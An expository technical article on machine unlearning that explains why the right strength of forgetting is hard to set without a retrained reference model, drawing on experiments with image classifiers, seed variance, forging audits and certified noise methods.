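# Choosing how strongly to unlearn when no retrained model is available

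## Unlearning, the retrained model and the settings that control forgetting

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. The field developed around privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company that deletes someone's photograph from its database still has a model that learned from it. According to *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board, erasure therefore involves deleting both the record and its influence on the model.

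The law is unsettled on whether every individual request requires the second part. *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that retraining is usually the wrong answer to one person's request, but concedes that no enforcement case has tested this position. Developers also have their own reasons to unlearn. Training sets contain wrong labels, outdated facts, biases and sometimes examples that an attacker planted, and a developer may discover them only after paying for the training run.

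Deleting the data and training a new model from scratch on what is left certainly works, but each new request then requires another full training run, and the developer has to keep the whole training set for this purpose. Removing one example's influence directly is hard because a neural network learns through a long series of small updates to its parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and each update depends on all the earlier ones. Shrishak adds that training is partly random and that nobody knows how a particular example shapes the parameters of a deep network.

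The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) uses the term "exact unlearning" only for methods whose models follow the same probability distribution as retrained ones. The definition refers to distributions because training is random, so two runs on the same data give different models. Exact unlearning can take less compute than full retraining if the developer plans for it. In the best-known design, SISA, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs, so that a deletion requires retraining only one shard. However, the developer must choose this design before training, and Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues note in *UnAct* (2026) that SISA loses accuracy when shards are small or deletions are frequent. Other developers have to use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to try to bring it close to what retraining would have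 produced.

### The retrained model as the reference

CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) took a classifier trained on all of these images and tried to make it forget half of those in the class "couch". That classifier is the original model. The roughly 250 couch images to be forgotten are the forget set, and the other training images, including the remaining couches, are the retain set. The retrained model is a new classifier trained only on the retain set.

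Forget error is the share of the forget set that a model gets wrong. For a forget set D_f with images x and labels y, and a model f that outputs a label:

Err(D_f) = 1 − (number of pairs (x, y) in D_f with f(x) = y) / |D_f|

Forget accuracy is 100% minus forget error. In the couch experiment, the retrained model still classified 47.4% of the forgotten images correctly, a forget error of 52.6%. Its training data excluded those couches but included 250 others, and it did about as well on couches from the test set (49.6%). When Dolgova and Stich removed 90% of the couches, the retrained model classified only 17.2% of the forgotten ones correctly.

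Utility is the model's performance on everything it should still handle, both the retain set and new data. The retrained model scored 99.9% on the retain set and 72.1% on the test set. Averages like these can hide damage. After gradient ascent, one of the approximate methods below, accuracy was 98.6% on the whole retain set but 66.6% on the couches the classifier was supposed to keep. The retrained model scored 99.7% on those couches.

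Another test for traces of the data is a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple version, in which a second classifier learns to separate forgotten examples from unseen test examples by the model's loss (a measure of how badly the model does on an example). With equal numbers of both, an accuracy of 50% means that the classifier does no better than chance, and the unlearning has succeeded by this measure.

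*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls retrained models "the gold standard", and most of the field treats them that way. However, Kurmanji and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar parameters, so closeness to a retrained model's parameters does not prove that the data's influence is gone. They also cite the opposite concern, that retraining can produce different models, so a method may be scored lower for not matching one particular retrained model. Both objections apply more to comparing parameters than to comparing behaviour. In practice, the reference for forget error is a range. In the couch experiment, the standard deviation across five runs was 3.2 percentage points.

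Approximate unlearning is used because it is faster than retraining. Dolgova and Stich needed 1,559 seconds on one graphics processor to retrain their classifier, 154 seconds for random relabelling and 1.8 seconds for gradient ascent. A 26-minute retraining run is practical, which is why so much of the controlled evidence comes from small image classifiers. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt write in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) that retraining large models is often computationally prohibitive.

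### What "strength" means in each family of methods

Every approximate method has at least one setting that controls how much it forgets. These settings differ in kind, so a value that suits one method can't be used to choose a value for another.

| Family | What it does to the original model | Strength setting | Forgets more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Takes training steps in reverse on the forget set | Learning rate, number of steps | Either is larger |
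| Random relabelling | Trains on the forget set with random labels | Number of epochs (passes through the data) | There are more epochs |
| Noise injection | Adds random numbers to parameters or updates | Standard deviation of the noise | It is larger |
| Damping | Shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set | Selection threshold | It is lower |
| Language-model objectives | Trains against the forget text, or pushes the model's internal activations off course | Weight of the forgetting loss, or steering coefficient | Either is larger |

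Ordinary training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent moves them the other way. If θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and ℓ for the loss on a forgotten example (x, y), each step is

θ_new = θ_old + η ∇ℓ(θ_old; x, y)

Nothing in this rule tells it when to stop. The loss can go on rising long after the model has become worse on the example than a model that never saw it. Many versions therefore add ordinary training on the retain set and weigh the two against each other. Kurmanji and colleagues call theirs NegGrad+, and it minimises

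β × (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (average loss on the forget set)

They set β to 0.95 in their small experiments and 0.9999 in their large ones, so the same method put 500 times more weight on forgetting in the small experiments. They report that small values of β make training diverge quickly.

Random relabelling disrupts the link between image and label. In the variant that *Deep Unlearn* (2024) describes, the forget set gets new random labels at every epoch, and the model trains on it together with the correctly labelled retain set. Noise injection and damping change the parameters more directly. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) groups them because both damage the parameters that hold information about the forget set. More noise makes a model less dependent on its training data, but it can also hurt performance, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) warns. Some methods have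 a mathematical guarantee that determines the noise level, but this reduces accuracy.

The usual reference for damping is *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2023). Its method shrinks a parameter if its importance to the forget set is more than a chosen multiple, the threshold, of its importance to the full training data. Muizz and colleagues searched for the best threshold on three versions of the CIFAR data and found 8, 15 and 50. They scored each candidate by its distance from the retrained model, adding the gap in accuracy on the forgotten class to the gap on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, with the other settings fixed, the distance was 20.66 percentage points at a threshold of 4, 0.29 at 8 and 93.49 at 10. The last is about the same as the distance for the model before unlearning (93.72), so applying another dataset's best threshold of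 15 to CIFAR-10 would have removed essentially nothing.

Unlearning methods for language models have similar settings. Some methods minimise a weighted sum of a forgetting loss and a retaining loss, and the relative weight controls how strongly the model forgets. Others push the model's internal activations on the forget text towards a random direction, and a steering coefficient controls how far.

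### The circularity

A sensible way to choose the strength would be to run the method at several settings and keep the one whose forget error is closest to the retrained model's, but getting that reference error requires retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues considered retraining just to measure it and rejected the idea because it "would defeat the purpose of unlearning". Anyone who has the retrained model can deploy it instead of the approximation.

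In the couch experiment, gradient ascent left the classifier with 68.6% accuracy on the forgotten couches. An engineer can tell that this is too high only by comparing it with the retrained model's 47.4%. The method stopped about 21 points short, a case of under-forgetting, in which the model still treats the forget set partly as data it trained on. The right accuracy also depends on how much of the class is being forgotten. If it had been 90%, an accuracy of 47.4% would have been far too high. Over-forgetting means pushing the error on the forget set above the retrained model's, or damaging other behaviour in the process. A practitioner without a retrained model has to guess an error target and tune towards it, so the quality of the result depends on how good that guess is.

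Research papers can obscure this difficulty because researchers working with small datasets do retrain. Muizz and colleagues report that they chose every setting in their main comparison, from 90 or 100 candidates per method, using a score that requires a retrained model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) reports that most unlearning algorithms are "highly sensitive to the choice of forget set", so it tests each baseline method at a grid of settings for every forget set (15 combinations of learning rate and epochs for gradient ascent) and reports the best score. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms at their best, but such scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a practitioner should expect, who can't identify the best setting without a retrained model.

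Unlearning settings can be chosen without a retrained model when the forget set is an entire class. A retrained model would have no such class to predict, so its forget accuracy is known to be 0 without training it. Muizz and colleagues tried taking, among the settings that bring forget accuracy to 0, the one with the highest accuracy on the other classes. In 8 of 9 cases, this was the same setting they would have chosen using the retrained model, and in the ninth it was only 0.03 points worse.

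A perfect forget error on a whole class is weak evidence that anything has been removed from inside the model. In the same experiments, simply disabling the classifier's output for the unwanted class came as close to retraining as any real method. Even for a whole class, the targets for other scores are still unknown. On CIFAR-10, a membership attack labelled 30.4% of the forgotten training images as members when run on a retrained model, which had never seen them, but at most 0.9% after any of the unlearning methods. The right value was evidently not zero, and nobody could have known it without retraining. When only half a class is forgotten, as with the couches, the target forget accuracy is unknown too.

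### Different purposes, different targets

How much the missing number matters depends on why someone wants to unlearn. Kurmanji and colleagues distinguish three purposes and define success differently for each.

The first is removing bias, where the labels in the forget set reflect behaviour that the developer never wants to see again. The developer therefore aims for the highest possible forget error, limited only by damage to the model's utility, and doesn't need a retrained model to set the target.

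The second purpose of unlearning is to resolve confusion caused by wrong labels in the training data. The forget set then holds the mislabelled examples, and unlearning succeeds if the model gives the correct labels. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes, trained a model on the result and then unlearned the 100 mislabelled examples. Out of 200 test images from the two classes, the original model mistook one class for the other 92 times on average, the retrained model 18 times and their method, SCRUB, 20 times. SCRUB trains the model to move away from the original model's outputs on the forget set while staying near them on the retain set. Because fewer mistakes are better whatever a retrained model would have scored, a developer can check for success with a modest set of correctly labelled images.

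Privacy is the third, and the hardest to tune for. The forget error should match the retrained model's, because a higher error can itself reveal whose data was removed. If a classifier recognises most couches it has never seen but fails badly on one particular couch, an observer can infer that somebody asked for that couch to be removed. Mirlach and colleagues make the general point that making a model worse on the forgotten examples is different from making it behave as if it had never seen them.

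Kurmanji and colleagues measured the effect by making a CIFAR-10 classifier forget 100 images from one class. Their simple attacker was right 65% of the time on the original model and 54% on the retrained one. After SCRUB, which pushes the error on the forgotten images as high as it can, the attacker was right 78% of the time, so unlearning left those images more exposed than they had been in the original model. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, which they chose using held-out data, lowered the figure to 59%.

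Increasing the unlearning strength until a membership inference attack does no better than guessing may not be a reliable way to set it. Shrishak points out that a well-built model may resist the attack before any unlearning, so the attack can score near 50% even if the model has forgotten nothing.

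## Why the right amount of forgetting cannot be known in advance

A retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten data can vary widely from one deletion to another, so a practitioner who can't retrain can't safely guess it from earlier deletions of a similar size. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening*, retrained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, after a series of different deletions. Its accuracy on the forgotten images ranged from 0% to 94.1%.

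Some of these deletions used CIFAR-20, which has the same photographs as CIFAR-100 but groups the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Babies, for example, share the label "people" with boys, girls, men and women. Forgetting the baby subclass means removing all the photographs of babies from the training data and keeping the rest of the "people" class.

| Forget set | Retrained model's forget accuracy | Share that a membership attack labelled as training data |
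|---|---|---|
| Any whole class | 0% | 0–13.5% |
| Mushroom subclass | 10.5% ± 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Rocket subclass | 10.7% ± 3.4 | 3.9% |
| Lamp subclass | 23.0% ± 4.7 | 4.3% |
| Baby subclass | 80.0% ± 3.4 | 44.8% |
| Sea subclass | 91.5% ± 1.9 | 52.1% |
| Random CIFAR-10 images | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 74.2% |

The five subclasses each have 500 training images, so the number of deleted examples is almost no help in predicting the target. A guess of 43%, the average of the five, would be off by at least 20 percentage points for every subclass. Accuracy on a given subclass varied by only 2 to 5 points between runs, so chance explains little of the difference between subclasses.

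The target can change even when the deleted photographs stay the same. A model retrained without CIFAR-100's baby photographs had 0% accuracy on babies when "baby" was its own class, and 80.0% when the same photographs were labelled "people". Tuning towards a membership attack score instead of accuracy doesn't avoid the problem, because the retrained model's score also varies widely, from 3.9% for rockets to 52.1% for the sea.

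### What the remaining data still teaches

The retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten examples depends on how much it can learn about them from the retain set. A model that has never seen a baby but has trained on 2,000 photographs of older people will usually call a baby a person. Tanks and tractors help less in recognising a rocket, even though all three share a label. Random deletions from CIFAR-10 are an extreme case. Schoepf and colleagues point out that a model retrained without one photograph of an aeroplane still has many similar ones to learn from, so it will probably classify the missing one correctly.

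*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in terms of what a method should remove. Under the standard definition, a method should remove only the additional knowledge that the model has because it trained on the forget set. The paper illustrates this with a dataset of shapes, where the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still gets the circles right because several other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because fewer other stars remain. A method that made the model fail on all three would have over-forgotten the circles.

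For a single training example, the memorisation score, which they take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman, measures this additional knowledge:

memorisation = P(correct if trained with the example) − P(correct if trained without it)

Both probabilities are over the randomness of training. A typical photograph of a cat should score near 0. A photograph of a cat with the wrong label "chair" should score near 1, since a model will give that answer only if it has trained on that image. Rearranging the formula gives the target accuracy for one deleted example, which is the original model's accuracy on it minus the memorisation score. But estimating the second probability requires training more than one model without the example.

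Even with a score for each example, a developer couldn't add the scores up to get the answer for a whole forget set. Deleting one rocket image leaves 499 others, so its score may be low, but deleting all 500 also removes the support each one gave the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues call the effect of one training example on the prediction for another "cross-influence". Dolgova and Stich note that when a developer deletes only part of a class, an image's class alone doesn't determine what the retrained model will predict for it, because other images of the class remain in the training data.

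### Linear regression, where the answer has a formula

In linear regression, a developer can calculate the right amount of forgetting exactly, which shows what is missing in a deep network. The model predicts a number xᵀθ from an example's features x and the parameters θ, and training minimises the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the developer wants the model to forget one example (x, y). Its residual, or prediction error, is r = xᵀθ − y.

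The gradient of r² is 2rx, so one step of gradient ascent with learning rate η is

θ_new = θ + 2ηr x

Multiplying by xᵀ and subtracting y gives the new residual:

r_new = r + 2η‖x‖² r = (1 + 2η‖x‖²) r

Here ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. Each step multiplies the residual by the same factor, which depends only on the learning rate and the example.

Retraining multiplies the residual by 1/(1 − h), and this factor depends on the other data too. The quantity h is the example's leverage:

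h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a matrix with one row of features for each training example. An example's leverage, h, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much its label affects the model's prediction for that example. If the developer raised the label by 1 and refitted the model, the prediction would rise by h. An example with many similar neighbours has low leverage because they would keep the prediction about the same without it.

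Gradient ascent reaches the retrained model's error after T steps, where

(1 + 2η‖x‖²)^T = 1/(1 − h)

If η‖x‖² is 0.05, each step increases the residual by 10%, and the number of steps needed is as follows.

| Leverage h | Retraining multiplies the residual by | Steps of gradient ascent to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 24 |

A developer who used 7 steps for all three examples would nearly double each residual. At h = 0.5, the result would be about the same as the retrained model's residual. At h = 0.1, it would be 75% larger than the retrained model's, and at h = 0.9 it would be only a fifth as large.

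The developer can look up the right row because h depends only on the features in the training data and can be computed without refitting. A deep network has no such formula, because its loss is not a simple quadratic function of the parameters and it learns its own features during training, so deleting examples changes the features too. Some methods approximate the calculation. Influence Unlearning, which Dolgova and Stich included in the couch experiment, uses an estimate of the network's counterpart to (XᵀX)⁻¹, but they still had to tune a scaling factor for it. The method left accuracy on the forgotten couches at 70.6%, compared with 47.4% for the retrained model.

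Even with the right number of steps, gradient ascent may not produce the retrained model, because it moves the parameters along x, while retraining moves them along (XᵀX)⁻¹x. The factor (XᵀX)⁻¹ is in effect the inverse covariance of the data, so retraining moves the parameters most in directions that the other data constrain least.

Suppose there are two features, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 10 and 2.5, and the forgotten example is x = (1, 1). Its leverage is 1/10 + 1/2.5 = 0.5, so retraining without it doubles its residual r and moves the parameters by (0.2r, 0.8r). If gradient ascent stops exactly where the residual has doubled, it moves them by (0.5r, 0.5r). Both models make the same error on the forgotten example, but on another example with features (1, 0), retraining shifts the prediction by 0.2r and gradient ascent shifts it by 0.5r. A practitioner who checked only the error on the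 forgotten example would see a perfect match and could miss harm to other examples.

### The reference is a distribution

A developer who could afford to retrain would still get only one of many possible retrained models. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss therefore compares two distributions. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

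P(retraining gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning gives a model in R) + δ

and that the same holds with the two procedures swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match, and when both are 0 the distributions are identical. Checking this properly would take many retrained models and many unlearned ones.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, measured how much training and unlearning seeds affect results. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers from 75 training seeds, then ran each unlearning method on every classifier with ten unlearning seeds. They did this for five forgotten classes in each of three settings: whole classes from CIFAR-100, whole classes from CIFAR-20 and subclasses from CIFAR-20. They kept each method's strength setting fixed within a dataset and measured forget accuracy on test images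 of the forgotten class.

Results often depended heavily on which original model the method started from. UNSIR, for example, damages the model's knowledge of a class by training on specially made noise, then repairs the rest. When UNSIR was used to remove whole classes, its forget accuracy had an average variance of 38.6 between training seeds and 22.9 between unlearning seeds, equivalent to standard deviations of about 6 and 5 percentage points. All of this variation came from the method, because a retrained model scores 0% on a missing class whatever the seed.

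For subclasses, random relabelling showed the opposite pattern, with a variance of 7.2 between training seeds and 43.4 between unlearning seeds. The largest variance was 455, between training seeds for Selective Synaptic Dampening on whole classes, which is a standard deviation of about 21 points. This is probably not typical of the method, because Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in its published code without retuning the threshold, and the original code gave a variance of only 0.1.

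Running a method many times on one original model can't make up for having only one. With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average score is

(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where the two σ² terms are the variances due to training and unlearning. A larger J shrinks only the second term. For UNSIR on whole classes, a 95% confidence interval 2 points wide would take an average of 184 training seeds, whereas many published evaluations use one. The implication for choosing a strength is discouraging. A setting that someone has calibrated carefully against a retrained model may under-forget or over-forget on another original model with the same architecture, data and forget set.

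*SUPREME* (2026), an evaluation framework for image unlearning, reports even larger swings over ten seeds. When random relabelling was used to forget randomly chosen images, the difference in forget accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models averaged 48.9 points, with a standard deviation of 34.0. Each seed also drew a different forget set, so the standard deviation doesn't isolate the effect of randomness in training.

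The evidence on language models is thinner but points the same way. Lanyon and colleagues ran a small test with five training seeds on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. With gradient ascent, the scores of individual seeds spanned nearly the full possible range. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models made-up facts, then built a retrained reference by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt this reference independently, the loss on nine facts in ten changed by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. They call any single retrained model "one realization of retraining" rather than the only possible result.

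This randomness makes the target imprecise but not meaningless. Lanyon and colleagues found that retrained models usually varied less between seeds than unlearned ones. In Schoepf and colleagues' results, retrained accuracy varied by at most 5 points for a given subclass and by 81 points between subclasses. For a practitioner, not knowing what a model would learn from the remaining data is a much bigger problem than not knowing the seed.

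### Is the retrained model the right standard?

Some researchers doubt that unlearning should aim to match a retrained model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a match doesn't prove that anything has been forgotten. Each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and quite different batches can have almost the same average. A developer with a complete log of the training run could therefore replace every batch that contained the forgotten example with one that didn't but leads to nearly the same step.

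Thudi and colleagues call this forging. An auditor who recomputes each step, allowing for small numerical errors, would accept the forged log, which ends at exactly the original parameters. If unlearning means reaching parameters that training without the example could have produced, the original model already meets that definition, and the developer need not change it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that developers need outside audits to show that they used the right one.

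Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that a verifier can easily detect current forgeries because the substituted gradients aren't close enough to the originals. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that the size of the set of successful forgeries is at most t^((d − r)/2), where t is the verifier's tolerance for error, d is the dimension of the data, and r is a smaller number that the analysis derives. With d − r = 20, a tolerance ten times stricter would shrink this limit by a factor of ten billion.

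These results make it less likely that a developer could fool an auditor, but Thudi and colleagues are still right that parameters alone can't show which data produced them. This objection applies less to the definition based on distributions, because that definition fixes the training algorithm in advance. They argue that forging could also reproduce the whole distribution if the developer changed how often training draws each batch, but the developer would then no longer be using the algorithm that the definition specifies.

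A model can also have forgotten the forget set without matching a retrained model. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2022) gives the example of a randomly initialised network, which holds no information about the forget set because it has never been trained, but would fail any test of similarity to a retrained model. Such a network is useless, but a more realistic example is a developer who retrains without the forget set, using different settings, and gets a different model.

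Goel and colleagues also prove that two simple networks can be arbitrarily close in both parameters and test error while differing almost as much as possible in fairness and in robustness to deliberately altered inputs. They propose a test like the label-swapping experiment of Kurmanji and colleagues, in which the evaluator plants a confusion in the forget set before training and unlearning has to remove it. A model trained only on the correctly labelled remainder should show no more than ordinary confusion, so the test doesn't depend on one particular retrained model. The test is good for comparing methods in a laboratory, but it can't be used for a real deletion request because the developer has already trained on the data.

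A match can also mislead if the evaluator asks too narrow a set of questions. Yang and Yeung compared unlearned language models with their retrained reference on the phrasings used in training, as is common practice. On reworded versions of the forgotten facts, models that looked adequate by this measure still had a loss that was, on average, 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. The problem here is the choice of questions, and Yang and Yeung still use the retrained model as their reference when they ask better ones.

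The objections are strongest against treating closeness to one model's parameters, or to its answers on a few inputs, as proof of forgetting. None of them provides another way to decide how many of the forgotten images of babies or rockets a classifier should still label correctly. For a privacy request, the retrained model is still the natural standard because it shows what would have happened if the person had never contributed data.

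Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend this standard for language models, where it is hardest to apply. They argue that without it, what counts as success depends on somebody's policy. A request to "forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, and each choice gives a different test. Once a developer has specified the forget set, retraining without it determines what should remain. If a fact in the forget set also appears in the retain set, it is not an error for the unlearned model to state it. A retrained model may also give partly correct answers, and a method that drives the score to zero by making the model refuse every question would then fail to match it.

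Meeting the standard can also require more than refusing to answer. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning data without permission and must now unlearn it. The model could refuse every question from that dataset and still keep the general skill it gained. Whether it should lose the skill depends on whether a model trained without the data would have it, and tests on the forgotten questions alone can't show whether it would.

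Triantafillou and colleagues would limit the standard to requests about specific examples. If a developer has a few samples of a dangerous behaviour and wants to remove all of it, they argue that the right reference is a model trained without any example of that behaviour. The developer may not be able to find all those examples in the training data, and then even unlimited computing power wouldn't produce the reference.

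Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible. They ask researchers to then use the best available substitute and state what it does and doesn't approximate. Their suggestions include repeating only the fine-tuning stage without the forget set, retraining a smaller model, and using the strongest checkpoint from before the forget set entered training.

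## How much noise to add

Adding random noise to a model's parameters can hide the forget set's remaining influence. The strength setting is the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and for some methods a proof determines its value. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this reduces the computation needed for tuning, because a developer can judge a setting by its guarantee instead of retraining or running membership attacks. But the proof requires an upper limit on the model's distance from the retrained model, and a developer who can't retrain has to get this limit some other way.

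### Hiding the gap to retraining

Certified methods guarantee (ε, δ)-unlearning, a formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set and the probability that the reference procedure does may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ.

Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have come from either procedure. If δ is zero, examining the model can raise the observer's confidence in either answer to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 60% for ε = 0.4 and 69% for ε = 0.8. The second number, δ, allows for rare failures, so developers want it to be very small.

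Definitions of unlearning often compare the unlearned model with something other than an ordinary retrained model. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. A method can therefore meet the definition by adding so much noise that both models are useless.

Certified methods usually first move the original model's parameters towards where retraining would have put them, then add Gaussian noise to hide the remaining gap. If the noise is much larger than the gap, the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining could produce overlap almost completely, and an observer can't reliably tell which process produced a particular model.

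The sensitivity bound Δ is an upper limit on the gap before noise is added. For ε below 1, a standard result from differential privacy (the theory of hiding any one person's data in a computation) gives a sufficient noise level:

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 12.1Δ. The developer has to add noise at this scale to every parameter separately, because they don't know which direction the gap points in. For d parameters, the length of the whole noise vector is about σ√d, so a network with a million parameters gets noise about 12,100 times as long as the gap it hides. Zhang and colleagues note that a more exact calculation allows less noise. Here it lowers σ to about 8.6Δ, which still makes the noise about 8,600 times as long as the gap.

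The formula also shows what a wrong guess costs. Suppose the developer assumes that Δ is 1 and sets σ to 12.1, but the true gap is 2. Solving for ε gives

ε = 2 × √(2 ln(1.25/10⁻⁵)) / 12.1 = 0.8

The developer would still report 0.4. The model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake, since the noise is the same either way. If the guess is too high, the guarantee holds, but the model has twice the noise it needed.

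### The constants that a deep network doesn't supply

In linear regression, Δ can be zero. The developer can calculate the retrained parameters exactly, so there is no gap to hide. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of calculation, a Newton step, as an approximation for deep networks:

θ_new = θ − (H + κI)⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how this loss curves, and I is the identity matrix. The convexity coefficient κ adds artificial curvature, because the inverse can otherwise become arbitrarily large. For this step they prove that

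Δ = 2C(MC + κ) / (κ + μ)

is a valid bound. C is the greatest length that the parameter vector may have, which the developer enforces during training. M is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the Hessian can change as the parameters move. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, μ, is negative if the loss curves downwards in some direction.

M and μ are properties of the network and its data. Zhang and colleagues say that finding a practical bound on a Lipschitz constant can be intractable for real tasks, so they set μ to 0 and set both M and L, a similar constant for the gradient, to 1. The proof also requires κ to exceed the norm of the Hessian, but that norm is hard to compute too, so they treat κ as a free setting. The last column below shows the resulting Δ.

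| Network and data | C | κ | Noise σ | Implied Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 220 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 200 | 0.001 | 44 |
| ResNet18, SVHN house numbers | 20 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 40.4 |

Δ depends heavily on the guesses for the first network. If μ were −0.5 instead of 0, Δ would double to 440, and if M were 10, it would be 2,020. Zhang and colleagues estimated the norm of this network's Hessian from small batches and got about 12.1, well above the κ of 1 that they used. They argue that a smaller κ still gives a valid but larger bound.

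Raising κ lowers the bound Δ without necessarily improving the model. As κ grows, the Newton step shrinks towards zero and Δ falls towards 2C, the greatest possible distance between two parameter vectors of length C. Zhang and colleagues retrained AllCNN to measure the real distance between the unlearned and retrained models. It stayed at about 26.2 as κ went from 10 to 10,000, while their calculated bound fell from 390 to 44. A developer could therefore have claimed an ε almost nine times smaller for a model that was no closer to the retrained one.

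Those calculated bounds may also be too low. A faster version of the method estimates the inverse Hessian from samples, which adds a second term to Δ. A later correction to the paper multiplied part of this term by (κ + L). With L = 1 and C = 20, the corrected term alone exceeds 1,600 for any network with at least 1,000 parameters. The published figure of 44 seems to predate the correction.

Zhang and colleagues chose a σ small enough to preserve accuracy, rather than using the bound to set it, and then calculated the resulting guarantee. They report ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. An ε of 100 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, and at δ = 1 every procedure meets the definition, including doing nothing. The constants in the table suggest even weaker guarantees. For AllCNN at δ = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 99,000. Zhang and colleagues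 acknowledge that guessing the constants can make the calculated level imprecise.

The chosen noise hardly changed the CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy on 1,000 forgotten images was 88.0% before unlearning and 87.8% afterwards, compared with 82.7% for the retrained model. On the other two datasets, the method came within 0.6 points of retraining, but the original model was already within 1.4 points. At these settings the proof provides little reassurance, and support for the method depends on the same comparisons with a retrained model that uncertified methods need.

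Later theory often keeps similar assumptions. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) extends certified unlearning to models that learn one task after another, but still assumes that the slope and curvature of the loss are bounded.

### Clipping instead of assumed constants

Koloskova and colleagues avoid these constants by limiting the quantities directly. They first clip the original model, shrinking its parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer. They then fine-tune on the retain set for T steps, clipping every gradient to length at most C₁ and adding fresh noise after each step.

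Clipping makes a worst case easy to calculate. Two clipped models can start at most 2C₀ apart, and with learning rate η, one step can push them at most a further 2ηC₁ apart, whatever the loss function looks like. In the simplest version of the method, the noise needed at each step is

σ = 3√(ln(1/δ)) × (C₀ + C₁ηT) / (ε√T)

The developer chooses every quantity on the right, so a bad guess about the network can't break the guarantee. A bad choice lowers accuracy instead, because clipping damages the model if C₀ is too small and noise damages it if C₀ is too large. This is an improvement for someone without a retrained model, who can measure accuracy on held-out data but can't measure ε.

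The noise can make the model very inaccurate. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ again, 100 steps, and a learning rate for which C₁ηT equals C₀, the formula requires a σ of about 5.1C₀ at every step, which builds up to about 51C₀ in each parameter by the end. The clipped gradients can move the whole model by at most C₀ over the same 100 steps, so they are unlikely to repair the damage. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in practice and report that their method outperforms existing baselines.

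Dolgova and Stich (2026) had less success with the method in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*. They tried it on a small vision transformer that had 88% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell below 20% once unlearning began and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

Dolgova and Stich trace part of the problem to the guarantee itself, which has to hold for any starting model. If the same procedure started from a randomly initialised network, the result would have to be nearly indistinguishable from the result of starting with the fully trained model. So if the trained model ended up accurate after T steps, the random one would too, and the developer could train an accurate network from scratch in T steps. The procedure therefore can't be guaranteed to give good accuracy with far less computation than retraining.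 They apply the argument to any method whose guarantee doesn't depend on how the starting model was produced and whose number of steps is fixed in advance.

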